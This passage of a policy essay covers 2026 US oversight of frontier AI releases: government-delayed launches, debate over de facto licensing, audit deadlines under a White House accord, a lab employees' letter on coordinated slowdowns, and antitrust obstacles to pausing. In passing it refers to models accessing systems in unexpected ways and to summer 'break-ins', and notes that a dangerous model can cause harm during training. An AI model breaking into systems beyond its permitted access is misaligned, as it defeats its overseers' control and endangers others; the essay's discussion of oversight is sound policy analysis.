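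It is hard to say whether this made users safer. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which made the product worse for some customers. It added that the Commerce Department's testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that strong, withdrawing the models was a drastic way to close a small gap. But the earlier testing had missed the gap, and Anthropic might have taken longer to close it if the models had stayed on sale.

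The episode is clearer evidence of who can overrule a lab. Anthropic had filed its draft prospectus 11 days earlier and had a strong reason to keep its best models available, but it turned them off the same day.

### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the model's planned launch on June 26. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Sam Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on June 24. At the government's request, OpenAI then launched it only as a limited preview. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the preview was limited to around 20 partners at first, that the government had to approve each customer, and that OpenAI had not expected such tight limits.

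When Altman announced the change, he called it "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government cleared a broad launch on July 8, so the public waited at least 12 days longer than planned.

This launch change is unusually well documented because the chief executive publicly described the original plan and said who had changed it. But neither side publicly reported a failed test or an unfinished check, so the delay is not evidence that GPT-5.6 was unready.

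Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, argued that these events together amount to a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order. Critics on the right agreed. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Dean Ball made a more practical complaint in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), writing that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

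The government denies that it licenses models. Its order rules out creating any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and the White House said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models. OpenAI also described its own case as voluntary, Fortune (2026) reported, but said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

Lutnick's statements make the denial harder to accept. He said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. When he withdrew the controls, he announced that "a license is no longer required" to export the two models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Anthropic therefore needed a licence for 18 days to give foreigners access to the models, while OpenAI, which needed none, behaved much as if it did.

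The order could not have created a compulsory system by itself. Just Security argued that the administration would need an existing or new law to do that, and that courts would quickly block an attempt without one. But a lab would have to bring the case, and few would want to sue the officials who will review their next model, especially just before an IPO.

Secrecy makes the review a poor check on readiness. Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House would share its framework only with companies that might take part. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information about it. A week later, a coalition asked Trump to release the framework in a letter published by ARI (2026), another advocacy group. A lab can't build an unknown requirement into its schedule, and outsiders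 can't tell a delay for safety from a political one.

Conner worried that a president could hold up one company's model while letting a competitor's through. The competitor would then have the advantage of launching first. Investors who wanted an earlier release would have a reason to value good relations with the White House as well as good engineering.

Anthropic objected to the June directive but said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner similarly asked Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review. Under such a law, a lab would at least know what it had to do before releasing a model.

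### Auditors by December 31

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on checks that the companies organise themselves. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Trump published the accord on September 29, 2026, with signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

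The Accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some in early December, and Stan (2026) listed them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX is now listed among the companies in place of xAI, which it owns.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
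| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check whether the company is keeping its promises |

The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a sensible response to the summer's break-ins.

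None of the deadlines is tied to a model's release, and Stan noted that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, release a model on January 2 and receive the first audit in the summer. Companies also choose and pay their own auditors, an arrangement with a mixed record in financial accounting.

An audit may still change how people behave inside a lab. Employees who want another week for a test could point out that an outsider will later ask why the lab skipped it. Shareholders care about a financial auditor's opinion, and a bad safety audit could eventually hurt a listed lab in the same way if the results become public, which the published deadlines don't require.

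Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning the Accord into binding regulation. A rule that linked the audit to each release, for instance by requiring an auditor's report before launch, could delay a release. It would also give a lab that wanted to launch sooner a reason to look for an auditor who works quickly.

### Pacing the frontier

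A lab that waits alone may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. In late July 2026, employees of the leading labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the American government to help build the means for a joint slowdown. The Next Web reported 1,134 signatures early on (*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and Willison later quoted a figure of 1,324. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist signed. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter called for tools to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

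The letter asked for the ability to slow down later, which is much easier to sign than a call for an immediate pause. OpenAI endorsed it as a company but put the need for pacing "at some point in the future", in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

On September 4, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier labs to set up a joint pacing framework immediately. On September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace across the industry, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days later.

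Critics saw hypocrisy in this pattern. OpenAI had called in June for an international organisation that could slow AI development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both labs had issued warnings, released powerful models and filed confidential IPO papers within about two weeks.

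But a lab can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this problem, which is also central to the economic models of racing. A lab with no intention of slowing down could also call for a joint slowdown, since the call commits it to nothing until the others accept.

A joint slowdown would help because much of the gain from an early launch is taken from rivals. If every lab waits an extra six weeks, none loses customers to a rival that launched sooner, and investors don't see one company falling behind the others. Each lab gives up only the revenue its new model would have added in those weeks.

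Some pressure would remain, because Anthropic would still have to pay for the computing capacity it has ordered and its shareholders would still want growth. A slowdown would also have to include every serious competitor, because if it lasted longer than the labs' lead over Chinese developers, those developers would overtake them.

An agreement that covered only release dates would also leave labs free to keep training and to use their new models internally. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said after the Hugging Face break-in that external release was "no longer the important barrier for harm". He argued that outsiders should start testing earlier because a dangerous model can do damage during training or testing.

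One way to do that is to place evaluators inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. An evaluator who had followed a model for months would have much less to do in the final week before release, so the lab would have less reason to resent the delay. The evaluator could also check whether the lab was keeping to a joint slowdown, which would address the problem of slow detection in Fudenberg and Koh's games.

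Resident evaluators can grow close to the people they inspect, and a lab that controls their access can quietly restrict it. They would need a right to stay and to publish that didn't depend on the lab's goodwill. Otherwise, they would be as dependent on the lab as today's testers are.

### What competition law may allow

Rivals who agree on when to sell their products normally risk breaking competition law. American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times their losses. A good motive often doesn't excuse one. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competition on price would endanger public safety.

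Two antitrust cases against carmakers are closer parallels to a pause in AI. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond what the law required. Both cases concerned holding back a technology that would have helped the public, whereas an AI slowdown is supposed to prevent harm. But they show that authorities will treat an agreement to slow technical progress as a possible cartel, even if the companies never discuss prices.

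American AI companies may jointly ask the government for new rules, as the pacing letter did. They can also usually share safety research and agree on testing methods. Agreeing not to release models before a set date is far riskier legally.

The government could reduce the antitrust risk to labs that agree on a waiting period before releases. Congress could exempt such agreements from antitrust law. The president can already approve some voluntary agreements between companies under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies that follow them a defence in antitrust cases. A law that set the same waiting period for every lab would avoid the problem altogether, because the labs wouldn't need to make an agreement with each other.

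*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme in which pauses depend on test results instead of a calendar. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work, and the other developers pause related work once notified. They resume only after adding adequate safeguards. In one version, a single auditor tests every lab's models, which would reduce rivals' need to exchange secrets, but the paper still identifies competition law as one of the main obstacles.

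### Whether a slowdown would favour the leaders

A shared pause could protect the companies that are already ahead. Their current models would stay competitive for longer, and they could spend less on the next ones without losing customers, which might please investors who want profits sooner. Cartels get roughly the same benefit by cutting production. Support from the leading labs is therefore weak evidence that a slowdown is in the public interest.

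The companies that might lose from a pause have been the most hostile to it. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta backed a letter in favour of open-weight models days before the pacing letter appeared. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the pacing letter, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the discussion at rival labs was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", The Next Web reported. Meta had fallen behind those labs, so it had a commercial interest in opposing a pause, and they had a commercial interest in supporting one.

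The leaders would not necessarily gain, though, because a follower could use the pause to catch up if the agreement restricted only the most capable models. Many of the letter's signatories were also employees whose shares might lose value if growth slowed.

The effect on competition depends heavily on the rule. A fixed delay for everyone would preserve the companies' current ranking, and expensive tests would keep out small companies that couldn't afford them. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, described pacing differently, as labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, Axios reported. If the standards were public and a newcomer could launch as soon as it met them, it would be much harder to argue that the rule protects the leaders. The American government's standards for reviewing models are still secret.
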